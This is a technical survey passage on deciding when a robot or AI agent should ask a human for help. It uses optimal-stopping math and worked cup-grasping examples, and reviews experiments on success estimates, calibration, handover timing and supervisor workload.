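At each moment, a monitor that resets the robot at every alarm can either reset it or let it finish. A robot that can ask for help at any step can also carry on and ask later if the attempt goes badly. Waiting gives it more evidence, but the cup may break in the meantime. This is an optimal stopping problem, the problem of choosing when to stop gathering evidence and act.

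### The choice at each step

Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and measure the cost of help in the same unit. If cleaning up after a failure takes five minutes and helping takes one, help costs 0.2. The best result the robot and its supervisor can expect from step t onwards is

W_t = max { F_t, G_t − k, E[W_{t+1} | H_t] − c }

- **F_t** is the robot's chance of success if it finishes alone and nobody checks on it again. This is the success estimate.
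- **G_t** is the chance of success if a helper takes over at step t, and **k** is the cost of that help.
- **E[W_{t+1} | H_t]** is the expected result of facing the same choice one step later, averaged over what the robot might see by then. H_t is everything it has observed so far.
- **c** is the cost of keeping a helper on call for one more step.

At the last step T, the robot can no longer wait, so W_T is the larger of F_T and G_T − k. The calculation starts there and works back to the first step, a method called backward induction.

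If keeping a helper on call has no drawbacks, committing the robot to finish alone is never better than waiting, because a robot that waits can still finish alone. The choice is then between asking for help now and waiting. If keeping a helper on call does have drawbacks, it may be best for the supervisor to leave a robot to finish alone when it is almost certain to succeed.

### Asking about the cup

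As before, the cup robot gets a good grasp in 75% of episodes. It succeeds 90% of the time after a good grasp and 10% of the time after a bad one. Suppose a helper succeeds 95% of the time when taking over at the start and 80% of the time when taking over after a bad grasp. Suppose also that help carries a penalty of 0.2 in either case, and that there is no penalty for keeping the helper on call.

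| Plan | Result after a good grasp | Result after a bad grasp | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Ask at the start | – | – | 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 |
| Ask only after a bad grasp | 0.90 | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.825 |

Waiting is better than either option in the top two rows, although comparing only those two would favor sending the helper in at the start (0.75 against 0.70). Waiting avoids using the helper in the three quarters of episodes that don't need help, and this outweighs the lower rescue rate in the others.

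Waiting loses its advantage if a bad grasp is hard to repair. With a rescue rate of r after a bad grasp, waiting is worth 0.675 + 0.25 × (r − 0.2), which equals 0.75, the value of asking at the start, when r is 50%. Below 50%, the robot should ask at the start, even though its estimate then is the same 70% in every episode. Below 30%, help after a bad grasp isn't worth requesting, so waiting is no better than never asking.

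The value of waiting also depends on the robot interpreting the new evidence correctly. Suppose it reports a 65% chance of success after a bad grasp, when the true chance is 10%. Asking for help at that point is worth 0.60, so the robot carries on, and the expected result of waiting falls to 0.70. If the robot also uses its own reports to plan ahead, it estimates at the start that waiting is worth 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.65, or about 0.84, and turns down help worth 0.75. It then does worse than a robot that never looks at the grasp, which would accept the help.

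A smaller error might do no harm. A robot that reported 55% after a bad grasp would still be 45 points too high, but it would ask for help because its estimate was below the 60% threshold. Calibration errors change the result only when they move an estimate across that threshold.

### The most accurate estimate can come too late

The robot could also ask at a third moment, after the attempt has ended and anyone can see whether the cup arrived. Suppose a helper can still rescue half of the failures then, for example by picking up an unbroken cup. The table shows what an ideal forecaster achieves if it can consider asking at only one of the three moments.

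| When it may ask | ECE | Brier score | Helper's success rate when asked | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0.21 | 95% | 0.75 |
| After the grasp | 0 | 0.09 | 80% | 0.825 |
| At the end | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.79 |

Calibration error is zero throughout, so it can't identify the best moment to ask for help. The Brier score is best at the end, when help is least effective. Asking at the end would work as well as asking after the grasp only if the helper could still rescue about 62% of the failures.

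The robot does better still if it may ask at any of the three moments. Backward induction gives the plan:

1. At the end, help for a failed attempt is worth 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30.
2. After a good grasp, waiting is worth 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.93, so the robot carries on.
3. After a bad grasp, waiting is worth 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.37 and asking is worth 0.60, so it asks.
4. At the start, waiting is worth 0.75 × 0.93 + 0.25 × 0.60, or about 0.85, so it waits.

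The best moment to ask for help depends on what the robot learns by waiting and how quickly the chance of rescue falls. OpenVLA's token confidence is best calibrated around the middle of an episode, but waiting until then can be too late. In the failures that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replayed with a later version of the model, the last good chance of rescue typically came well before the midpoint of the episode.

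### Sequential tests

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced tests for a related problem. The tester doesn't fix the number of observations in advance, but after each one accepts a hypothesis, rejects it or takes another observation.

Suppose a sensor in the robot's hand detects slipping in 60% of readings when the grip is bad and 20% when it is good. The likelihood ratio of a bad grip to a good one starts at 1. Each slip triples it (0.6 / 0.2), and each steady reading halves it (0.4 / 0.8). If the supervisor accepts a 10% chance of error in either direction, Wald's approximation gives stopping points of 9 and 1/9. The robot therefore concludes that the grip is bad after two slips in a row, which bring the ratio to 9, or that it is good after four steady readings in a row, which bring it to 1/16. If the readings are mixed, the test continues until the ratio reaches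 or passes one of the stopping points.

In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low as those of the sequential probability ratio test needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. But the proof assumes that observations are independent and come from the same distribution. A robot's camera images depend heavily on one another, and a good grip can turn bad while the robot watches. The test also doesn't account for deadlines, and detecting a bad grip is of little use once the cup has fallen.

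A deadline makes the best stopping point depend on the time left. Yu (2026), in *CC-AOS*, sets out the recursion for a system that must classify a sequence after at most h more observations:

V_h(s) = min { g(s), λ + C_h(s) }

Here s is the information the system has now, g(s) is the expected loss if it answers immediately, λ is the loss added by one more observation, and C_h(s) is the expected loss after that observation if the system then continues optimally. The system answers as soon as g(s) ≤ λ + C_h(s). This is the robot's recursion written in terms of losses, except that waiting here only adds λ, whereas for a robot it can also destroy the chance of rescue.

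For example, a system that only predicts whether the cup will arrive is wrong 30% of the time before the grasp and 10% of the time after it, so observing the grasp is worth up to 0.20 for prediction. For a supervisor deciding whether help is needed, the same observation is worth only 0.075, partly because the helper's success rate falls from 95% to 80% in the meantime.

Solving the recursion exactly may not always be worthwhile. Yu trained one network to handle many combinations of price and deadline. On recordings of engine noise, its average cost was 15.75% lower than that of methods fitted separately to each combination, but it only matched that of a constant threshold Yu had tuned on earlier data.

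### Early classification of time series

Researchers who study time series face the same trade-off when, for example, a hospital has to decide from a patient's incoming measurements whether to operate. Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2020), in *Early Classification of Time Series*, add up two costs, the expected cost of a wrong answer at time t and the cost of having waited until t:

f(x_t) = E[C_m | x_t] + C_d(t)

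where x_t is the series so far, C_m is the cost of a misclassification and C_d(t) is the cost of delay, which never falls over time. They credit a 2015 paper by Dachraoui and colleagues with first stating the problem this way.

A myopic rule decides from the evidence so far, for instance by answering once confidence passes 90%. Achenchabe and colleagues' rules instead estimate the total penalty for errors and delay at each later time, and answer now only if no later time has a lower estimated penalty. To make these estimates, they sort complete past time series into groups and measure how often the classifier errs in each group at each time. The rules beat a strong myopic method under a wide range of delay penalties, and Achenchabe and colleagues attribute much of the advantage to looking ahead.

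A robot could use its past episodes to decide whether to ask now or wait. From attempts that looked like the current one, it could learn how much its success estimates usually improve over the next 20 steps. It would also need to know how much less a helper could do by then, which ordinary recordings don't show.

*Early and Revocable Time Series Classification* (2021) warns that looking ahead can produce poor decisions when the forecasts of future cost are wrong. The cup robot makes this kind of mistake when it reports 65% after a bad grasp. The paper also considers decisions the system can reverse, as a supervisor does by returning control to the robot. *Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes* (2026) covers costs that drift after training, as they would if the supervisor became busier during the day.

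### Help that takes time to arrive

The cup example assumes that the helper arrives at once. If the helper takes several seconds, the calculation should use the rescue rate at the time the helper arrives. Suppose a helper who sets out only after a bad grasp arrives in time to rescue 40% of those episodes instead of 80%. Waiting is then worth 0.725, and asking at the start is again the better choice.

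The supervisor could also alert the helper at the start and cancel the request if the grasp is good. If the alert lowers the value by 0.03 and the helper arrives just as the robot grasps the cup, this option is worth 0.825 − 0.03, or about 0.80, which is more than either alternative.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, analyse requests like this for software agents that lack a piece of information, such as a buyer's latest acceptable delivery date. In each period, an agent can search old records for the answer or do other work, and it can also send a question to a person who is only sometimes available. It can keep searching while it waits for a reply and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

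The best policy for an agent with nothing else to do is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed, then ask. In one example, the agent asks immediately if interrupting the person is up to 1.5 times as bad as one period of delay. It asks after one failed search if interrupting is 3 times as bad, and after six if it is 60 times as bad.

An agent can do better by asking earlier if it has other work to do. In another example, the records have a 50% chance of containing the answer and the person is available half the time. An agent with nothing else to do should search first. An agent with one period of other work should ask immediately, because the answer can arrive while it works. This raises the chance that the person ends up answering from 50% to 75%, but the agent still does better overall than if it had searched first. Similarly, a robot could call for help before a difficult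 grasp and approach the cup while it waits.

Wang and colleagues also prove that when several agents share one person, no score calculated from each agent's own situation can always pick the right question to answer first. In their example, one agent has an urgent task and a 75% chance of finding its answer alone, and a second has a less urgent task and a 10% chance. The person should help the urgent agent first. But if a third agent that can't find its answer alone joins the queue, the person should start with the second agent, because the urgent one will probably find its own answer, leaving the person free to help the third. A supervisor of several robots would face the same difficulty, since a robot's success estimate doesn't account for the others in the queue.

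The model assumes that agents know all of these probabilities and that the person's answers are always correct. In the model, delay adds a penalty but never makes a task impossible, so it leaves out the main reason for a robot to ask early.

### Interrupting too early

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues argue that better prediction need not lead to better outcomes for robots. They cite two 2026 studies of language-model agents, which show what can go wrong when a system acts on a prediction of failure.

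Vasudev and colleagues' break-even failure rate, h / (r + h), follows from the first two terms of the recursion, which also bring in the cost of help. With p again the failure rate without help, r the share of failures rescued and h the share of successes ruined, F = 1 − p and G = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − h). Help is better when G − k is greater than F, which rearranges to

p > (h + k) / (r + h)

Even a small penalty can change the threshold considerably. For the repairs in *CheckVLA*, the threshold rises from 11% with no penalty to 19% with a penalty of 0.02 per repair.

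The formula has no term for waiting, but the experiments show that timing matters. On a question-answering benchmark, a critic model monitored the agent and interrupted when it predicted failure. Whenever its interruptions turned a success into a failure, the agent would otherwise have answered correctly within its first two steps. In one case, the agent had the right answer immediately, but after three interruptions it searched at length and gave the wrong year.

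One agent answered 57% of the questions correctly without interruptions, 51% when the critic could interrupt at any step, and 53% when the critic could interrupt only after the fifth step. Vasudev and colleagues recommend not interrupting during the first two steps.

On ALFWorld, the set of simulated household tasks, the same agent succeeded 5.8% of the time without interruptions. Undoing its last action whenever the critic predicted failure raised this to 7.9%, but doing so only late in the task lowered it to 4.3%. These differences are smaller than the four percentage points that the experiment could reliably detect. Their direction is still what we would expect from the stopping problem, since an agent that nearly always fails has little to gain from waiting, unlike one that usually succeeds and has a lot to lose from an early interruption.

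### Why recalibration left decisions unchanged

Zhang and colleagues used Platt scaling to correct the confidence that agents stated on ALFWorld. This almost eliminated the calibration error and improved the Brier score from 0.397 to 0.110, but decisions were no better, and the average loss from choosing the wrong action stayed at 0.318.

The scaling function T keeps the agent's situations in the same order, so for any score s and threshold t,

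T(s) > T(t) exactly when s > t

For any threshold on the corrected scores, a supervisor could therefore pick out the same situations with a different threshold on the raw scores.

Correction did help in the cup example, where changing a report of 65% to 10% raised the expected result from 0.70 to 0.825. That robot compared its report with a fixed threshold of 60%, calculated from the cost of help and the rescue rate. Zhang and colleagues instead chose new thresholds from recorded outcomes after each correction, so a raw score could do as well as a corrected one. They note that their argument doesn't cover fixed thresholds like the cup robot's. Calibration is therefore most useful to a supervisor who has no records for tuning a threshold, or whose costs change too often for the records to stay relevant.

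Even a perfectly calibrated estimate of the robot's own success can't show whether help would work. Suppose that after half of the bad grasps the cup is crooked in the robot's grip, and a helper succeeds 95% of the time. After the other half, the cup hangs over the edge of the table, and a helper succeeds only 5% of the time. The robot's own chance is 10% in both cases. A supervisor who sees only this number must treat them alike. Since the average rescue rate is 50%, waiting until after the grasp is worth 0.75, no more than asking at the start. A supervisor who can tell the two cases apart helps only with the crooked cups, and waiting is worth 0.78.

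Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters by training the same kind of monitor to predict different things. The table shows the average loss on ALFWorld from the decisions each version led to.

| What the monitor learned to predict | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent would fail alone | 0.513 |
| The value of letting the agent continue | 0.451 |
| Whether help would succeed | 0.124 |
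| The value of help | 0.094 |
| The value of continuing and the value of help | 0.069 |

The monitors in the top two rows estimate the recursion's F, those in the next two estimate G, and the one in the last row estimates both. The helper was an expert planner that could rescue many failing attempts. When it could take only two or three steps before stopping, monitors that predicted just the effect of help did worse on average than those that predicted failure. Only the monitor that predicted both still did better than predicting failure. All of these tasks are text-based simulations, in which handing over is instant and nothing breaks.

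### Learning the value of waiting

These monitors learned from the outcomes of agents that either received help immediately or ran to the end without it. They therefore learned to compare help now with no help at all. A supervisor who sends the helper to the cup robot at the start makes the same comparison.

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, include the third option for a robot that explores tunnels and may get stuck. At each step, the robot continues or asks a person to suggest a route. It learns the value Q of each choice from recorded missions:

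Q(z_t, a_t) ≈ r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γⁿ⁻¹ r_{t+n−1} + γⁿ max Q(z_{t+n}, a′)

Here z_t summarizes recent observations, a_t is the choice made, each r is a reward for progress or for a useful request, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The last term is the value of the best choice n steps later, so it includes the option of asking then. The same network also learns to predict how much progress the robot will make alone and how much after help. These two predictions correspond roughly to F and G.

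In simulation, Jiang and colleagues compared this policy with a simpler one that asked for help whenever predicted progress alone was below a cut-off and predicted progress with help was above a cut-off. The full policy explored about 6% more area with both simulated experts and simulated novices. In replays of 40 situations, the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help than when it continued alone from nearly the same starting point.

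However, the rewards its designers chose largely determine when this robot asks for help. A request that leads to progress earns between 6 and 11 points, compared with 1 point for an ordinary step of progress, and the robot loses no points for using the helper's time. A supervisor with other work to do might prefer a robot that asks less often.

A trial with 20 people and a real four-legged robot compared the learned policy with a fixed rule that raised an alert whenever the robot got stuck or stopped making progress. With the learned policy, the robot explored more ground (678 square metres against 596) and made fewer requests (10.7 per session against 17.0). The trial didn't include the policy with two cut-offs, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from taking later choices into account.

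## What happens when a robot's request hands control to a helper?

The cup example assumed that the supervisor knows the helper's chance of success in advance. Experiments can measure that chance, but they differ in who answers the request, which may be a person or a stronger robot policy that takes over instantly. In some experiments nobody answers, because the researchers only check whether the request came at the right moment. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to April 2026, describes intervention triggered by uncertainty as an immature area of the field.

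### A stronger policy as the helper

Huang and colleagues tested whether acting on VLAConf's success estimate makes a robot succeed more often. The VLA π0.5 attempted 300 episodes of LIBERO's Goal suite, 30 for each of the suite's ten tasks. When the estimate fell low enough, an expert policy took over for up to four chunks of planned movements before π0.5 resumed. Each episode allowed one handover, and no person took part.

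The table compares VLAConf with three other ways of choosing when to call the expert. The last column gives the gain in successes per handover.

| Trigger | Episodes with help | Success rate | Extra successes per handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0% | 88.7% | – |
| VLAConf | 10.0% | 94.7% | 0.60 |
| VLAConf | 20.0% | 94.3% | 0.28 |
| VLAConf | 30.0% | 92.0% | 0.11 |
| Fixed time | 9.0% | 91.0% | 0.26 |
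| Fixed time | 22.3% | 92.7% | 0.18 |
| Fixed time | 27.3% | 94.0% | 0.19 |
| Random episodes | 9.0% | 89.7% | 0.11 |
| Every episode | 100% | 92.3% | 0.04 |

At the 10% level, 30 handovers led to 18 more successes than no help. If the other 270 episodes ended as they would have anyway, at least 18 of the 30 requests came in episodes that would otherwise have failed, compared with the three or four expected if the requests had been random.

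VLAConf's success rate did not improve with more handovers. It fell to 92.0% when the handover rate rose from 10% to 30%, and it was 92.3% with a handover in every episode. The expert's skill does not explain the decline, because it succeeded in 97.7% of episodes when it did the whole task itself. The additional handovers mostly interrupted attempts that were already on course, and some may have caused those attempts to fail. The decline could also be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals at 10% (92.3% to 97.0%) and 30% (89.0% to 94.7%) overlap.

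The fixed-time trigger calls the expert at a set moment, regardless of what the robot is doing. Episodes end as soon as the robot succeeds, so a late call reaches only the attempts still running. In the 9.0% row, 27 episodes received help and 27 failed. Failed LIBERO episodes run to the time limit, so the 27 that failed must be the same 27 that received help. The expert therefore seems to have arrived too late to rescue any of them. The 91.0% would then be π0.5's own success rate in that run, 2.3 points above its rate in the run without help, so chance could account for a similar part of VLAConf's gain.

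Calling for help earlier worked much better. With 82 episodes receiving help, only 18 failed. Near the 30% level, the clock scored higher than VLAConf (94.0% against 92.0%), although those intervals overlap too.

The experiment also gave VLAConf an advantage that a working robot would not have. Huang and colleagues ranked the complete recordings of the test episodes by their highest risk score, then set the threshold so that the robot would ask for help in exactly 10% of them. They call this analysis "retrospective". A supervisor would have to set the threshold beforehand, and the robot might then ask for help in, say, 4% or 25% of episodes.

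### A question or a correction

A low success estimate does not show what kind of help would work. A robot may be able to insert a block but not know which hole the user means, or it may understand the instruction and lack the skill. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, built a system that separates these cases. It has three steps:

1. The robot's policy proposes ten possible movement sequences from the current scene.
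2. A network predicts what the cameras would see after each sequence, and a vision-language model describes each result in a sentence.
3. Another vision-language model assigns a probability to each description, according to how well it fits the instruction, and to the option "none of the above".

The robot keeps every option whose probability is above a cut-off. Yuan and colleagues set the cut-off by conformal prediction from 80 pairs of starting scenes and instructions, so that in at least 85% of new episodes the robot keeps all the correct options. The table uses the probabilities from their illustration and an example cut-off of 0.30.

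| Instruction | Back left hole | Back right hole | Misses the hole | None of the above | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the back left hole | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Inserts the block |
| Use the hole on my dominant-hand side | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.15 | Asks "left or right?" |
| Use the front left hole | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.87 | Asks a person to correct its movement |

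The system depends on probabilities that are not overconfident. If all ten sequences happen to use the right-hand hole, a model that sees only those options will favour the right and forget that the user may be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model list the user's possible intentions θ first, and then combine them:

P(option) = Σ P(option | θ) × P(θ | instruction)

If the model assigns a 10% chance to the user being left-handed, it assigns about 10% probability to "none of the above".

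They tested the system on one simulated task and two tasks with a physical Franka arm, using 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions for each task. The table gives the success rate on the ambiguous instructions. The second column is for a similar system that has no calibration and never asks.

| Task | Robot alone | Chooses without asking | Asks questions | Asks, after training on corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
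| Nut on a peg (simulated) | 25% | 25% | 55% | 65% |
| Cup in a bin | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Block in a hole | 30% | 40% | 55% | 70% |

Each trial is worth five points, so the smaller differences could be chance, but the order is the same in all three tasks. Questions alone added 15 to 30 points, and the person never had to touch the robot.

When the system asked for a correction, a person moved the arm with a teleoperation device. The success rates count only episodes in which the robot chose a movement that worked, so they exclude these rescues. The corrections trained a small add-on network for later episodes. The experiment shows that the robot asks at sensible times and learns from the corrections, but it doesn't measure how often a person can save an attempt.

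On the cup task, the person making corrections controlled the arm for 6% of the steps. That share was 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its policy disagreed. This measure counts a question as one step, however long the person takes to read and answer it, and leaves out the time a person spends watching a robot that never asks.

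### Requests based on token uncertainty

*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) trained a small network to decide, before each chunk of movements, whether π0-FAST should ask for help. For every token, the network receives the probability of the chosen token, the spread of probability over the alternatives, and estimates of how much of the model's uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data and how much from gaps in what it has learned.

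No helper took over in this study. The researchers compared the requests with labels on recorded episodes of a real arm in a toy kitchen. They trained one version on an expert's labels marking each chunk that did not advance the task, and another only on whether the episode succeeded.

On familiar tasks, the version trained on step-by-step labels made the right decision 89% of the time. It caught 78% of the steps that needed help, and 80% of its requests were justified. The version trained on outcomes caught 19% of the steps that needed help. A simple conformal threshold on the spread of probabilities caught about three quarters of them, but fewer than a third of its requests were justified, and its accuracy was about 50%. This fits the earlier finding that plain summaries of OpenVLA's token probabilities are poor predictors of success, while a trained network can extract more information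 from those probabilities.

Karli and colleagues also measured when the requests came and how many there were.

| Version | First request in a failed episode | Requests per failed episode | Requests per successful episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step labels | Step 5.6 | 7.1 | 0.71 |
| Outcome labels | Step 7.9 | 1.6 | 0.12 |
| Simple threshold | Step 6.9 | 1.7 | 0.46 |

The request rates imply that an episode lasted about 15 of these steps. The version trained on step-by-step labels therefore asked for help a little over a third of the way through a failing attempt, and the one trained on outcomes asked about halfway through. The version that asked earlier also made six times as many interruptions in episodes that succeeded. A "needs help" mark means only that the robot's movement was not useful. It does not show that a person could have done better from there.

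### A success estimate with a human budget

The idea of switching control on an estimated chance of success is older than VLAs. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, used it to decide when a robot in training should call its teacher. They define risk as

Risk = 1 − Q

where Q is the value of the robot's planned action, learned step by step with a temporal-difference method. Q is close to a success estimate, but it discounts distant successes. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a robot that is certain to finish in 50 steps has a Q of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, and therefore a risk of 0.39. Hoque and colleagues accept this because Q only has to separate risky states from others.

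The robot calls a person if the risk is high or the situation is unfamiliar. It judges unfamiliarity by how much several copies of its policy disagree. The supervisor names a budget, such as requests in 1% of steps, and the system sets separate thresholds for risk and unfamiliarity, each at the level that the top 1% of past states exceeded. In a simulated task where the robot threads a ring over a cylinder, unfamiliarity triggered a switch in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%, so together they exceeded the 1% budget.

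The rule for returning control to the robot is stricter than the rule for handing it to the person. The robot's risk must be below the median of past states, and the action it would take must be close to the person's. Without a gap between the thresholds for handing over and returning control, control could pass back and forth every few steps.

With one person on call, the robot completed the ring task in 20 of 20 attempts, compared with 73 of 100 alone. In a cable-routing task on a physical surgical robot, it succeeded in 15 of 15 attempts with a person on call and 12 of 15 alone. Letting the robot request help worked as well as having a person watch constantly and choose when to step in, which also succeeded in 20 of 20 and 15 of 15 attempts.

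The helper's workload depends on more than the number of steps under human control. Hoque and colleagues write the burden as

B = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of switches to human control in an episode, I is the number of actions the person takes each time, and L is the delay of switching there and back, measured in robot steps. If L is large, one long intervention is much cheaper than several short ones.

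In one test, 10 participants each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching memory game. When a robot asked for help, the participant left the game, steered the robot until it no longer needed help, then returned to the game. Each session lasted 350 steps.

| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Average robot idle time (steps) | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
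| Person watches and decides | 10.6 | 198 | – | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 38.4 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 37.1 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 25.8 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

The earlier methods SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger make the robot ask for help when they predict that its action will differ from the person's. This difference can be harmless while the arm moves through empty space, but even a small one can matter when the ring is at the cylinder.

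SafeDAgger's interventions were short, about 11 actions each, compared with about 23 for ThriftyDAgger. If every switch added five steps, SafeDAgger's total burden would rise from 234 to about 345 steps, nearly the whole session, and ThriftyDAgger's would rise from 179 to about 219. Participants found both SafeDAgger and constant watching more frustrating than ThriftyDAgger. Hoque and colleagues attribute the frustration with SafeDAgger to its frequent switches. Constant watching was probably more frustrating because it is hard to follow three robots at once.

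### Expert and novice helpers

Jiang and colleagues trained a tunnel-exploring robot to weigh asking for help now against asking later, and their simulations show how much the helper's skill matters. They built two simulated users from recordings of 27 people, one from the stronger performers and one from the weaker. Both answered every alert immediately, and their only job was to pick a point on the map for the robot to walk to.

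| Helper and alert rule | Area explored | Recovery time | Area per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, fixed rule | 199 m² | 71 s | 8.3 m² |
| Expert, learned policy | 232 m² | 29 s | 21.1 m² |
| Novice, fixed rule | 190 m² | 101 s | 4.7 m² |
| Novice, learned policy | 217 m² | 41 s | 16.7 m² |

Recovery time runs from the alert until the robot explores effectively again. Because the simulated users never hesitated, the differences come only from where they sent the robot and when it asked for help. The robot explored more with a novice and the learned policy than with an expert and the fixed rule, so better timing helped more than expertise did.

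In the live trial, 20 participants, most of them novices, each supervised the robot for three ten-minute sessions, one without alerts and one with each of the two alert rules. They also had to check the robot's photographs of objects throughout.

| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
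| Area per alert | – | 50 m² | 73 m² |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Recovery time | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The fixed rule's alerts increased the explored area only slightly compared with no alerts. The rule sent an alert when a robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds, which participants could often see on the map anyway. Participants said they watched for robots that stopped, slowed down or returned to areas already explored.

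Even with the learned policy, more than a third of alerts led to no useful intervention. The difference in recovery time was not statistically significant, and trust in the robot was about the same in all three conditions.

### When people step in without being asked

People also take over on their own judgement, and their timing shows what they respond to. For *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated arm as it learned three manipulation tasks. The participants saw two camera views and could take over at any time with a 3D mouse.

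To find out what prompted the takeovers, the researchers trained a reference value function V\*, which is high when the goal is close. They then compared two explanations. One is that people react to a bad movement. The other is that people react when the task has stopped advancing, which the researchers measure as the change in V\* over the last k steps:

V\*(s_t) − V\*(s_{t−k})

If this change is below a threshold, the model predicts that the person will step in. The researchers chose the threshold and the value of k, up to 32 steps, by testing which settings best fitted the recordings.

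The quality of the robot's current movement was almost the same whether or not people intervened. Recent progress predicted interventions better, though still not well.

| Prediction based on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses at the human rate | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Quality of the current movement | 0.114 | 0.449 |
| Recent progress | 0.175 | 0.606 |

The progress model predicted about 60% of the interventions, but fewer than one in five of its predictions were right. The instructions may also have affected the result, because the researchers told participants to intervene when the robot was unsuccessful or making too little progress.

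In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied people who stood next to a real robot arm and corrected it by hand. The 120 participants watched the arm place blocks into coloured holes and made 3,585 corrections in 7,435 episodes. By design, the arm sometimes aimed slightly off target or at the wrong colour.

Most first corrections came late in the movement. Only 6.5% came before 70% of the planned path, so the researchers studied cut-offs from that point onwards. A network given several features of the motion predicted the corrections better than one given only the efficiency of the path. The features that helped included whether the hand moved directly towards the goal and whether its direction stayed consistent. Removing the distance to the goal improved the predictions at most cut-offs, so people seem to watch how the arm moves more than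 how far it still has to go.

The corrections came late partly because an observer may not be able to tell which hole the robot is aiming for until the hand is close. They still rescued many blocks, because a person can push the arm a few centimetres at the end. A late correction would not help once a glass has tipped over.

People who wait for the robot to stall before taking over will also tend to be late. In *RESCUE*, the stall monitor typically raised its alarm long after the last good chance of rescue. A success estimate would be most useful to a supervisor if it gave warning before the robot visibly stalled.

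### How good human corrections are

In the cup example, the helper had an 80% to 95% chance of success, but the recordings in *Q-OIL* suggest that brief human corrections can be much less effective. Teegavarapu and colleagues calculated that, on average, the task would still need 3.16 times as many steps after a human intervention as after the best available movement. The ratio was 1.91 when people demonstrated the whole task from the start.

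They also scored each whole stretch of human control by how much closer it brought the robot to its goal. In 83% of these stretches, the robot advanced more slowly than it would have under the reference policy, and in 30% it ended up further from success than when the person took over. The person's movement was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

These figures may understate how good the human corrections were. The reference policy measures distance along the route it prefers, so a person who regrasps an object from the other side may have a good plan that scores poorly. Moving back from a bad position can also look like lost progress at first. But the participants were already familiar with teleoperation and steered through two camera views, as a remote supervisor would, so a lack of skill does not explain the weak corrections. A supervisor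 who sets the value of help at 95% will ask for it too often.

### How many robot steps a takeover takes

Recovery times in the live trial of the exploring robot give one measure of human delay. They averaged 11.0 seconds with the learned policy and 14.0 seconds with the fixed rule, but varied widely (standard deviations of 10.4 and 11.9 seconds). The table converts these times into steps for two robots from earlier sections.

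| Time | OpenVLA, about 6 steps a second | *CheckVLA*'s household robot, 10 steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6 steps | 10 steps |
| 11 seconds | 66 steps | 110 steps |
| 14 seconds | 84 steps | 140 steps |

For comparison, OpenVLA-OFT's median success on LIBERO-plus took 97 steps. A supervisor who needed 11 seconds could miss most of such an attempt.

Recovery time included the time participants took to notice the alert, turn away from the photographs, work out from the map what had gone wrong and choose a destination, plus the time the robot took to walk there. The trial did not time these steps separately, so it doesn't show how long people took to regain their awareness of the robot's situation. Someone already holding the controls of a robot arm would need less time.

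Without a much earlier warning, even a quick person would often miss the deadlines in *CheckVLA* and in *PREFAIL*'s tray-carrying task, where alarms typically left less than two seconds to respond.

Pausing often removes the deadline for help to arrive. In Hoque and colleagues' study, robots that needed help waited while the participant dealt with another robot, so delays left them idle but did not make the task fail. An arm holding a cup securely above a table can also wait, but an arm can't wait if a cup is slipping from its fingers or if it is swinging a loaded tray. For those tasks, the robot needs either an automatic response or a helper who is watching before the difficult step begins.

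### The burden of frequent alerts

Frequent alerts take time from a supervisor's other work. With the fixed rule, participants in the exploration trial received an alert about every 35 seconds. Their 17.0 alerts, at a recovery time of 14.0 seconds each, come to roughly 240 seconds, or 40% of the session. With the learned policy, 10.7 alerts at 11.0 seconds each come to about 120 seconds, or 20%.

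Most of the reduction came from cutting alerts that did not lead to progress. Based on the average success rates, about 8 of the fixed rule's 17 alerts led to progress and 9 did not. The learned policy had about 7 alerts that led to progress and 4 that did not.

Too few alerts can also cause problems. Participants' workload was highest in the sessions without alerts, because they had to keep checking the robot while they sorted photographs. They described the alerts as reminders to look back at it. Jiang and colleagues also note that infrequent requests can leave operators less aware of the situation when they are needed.

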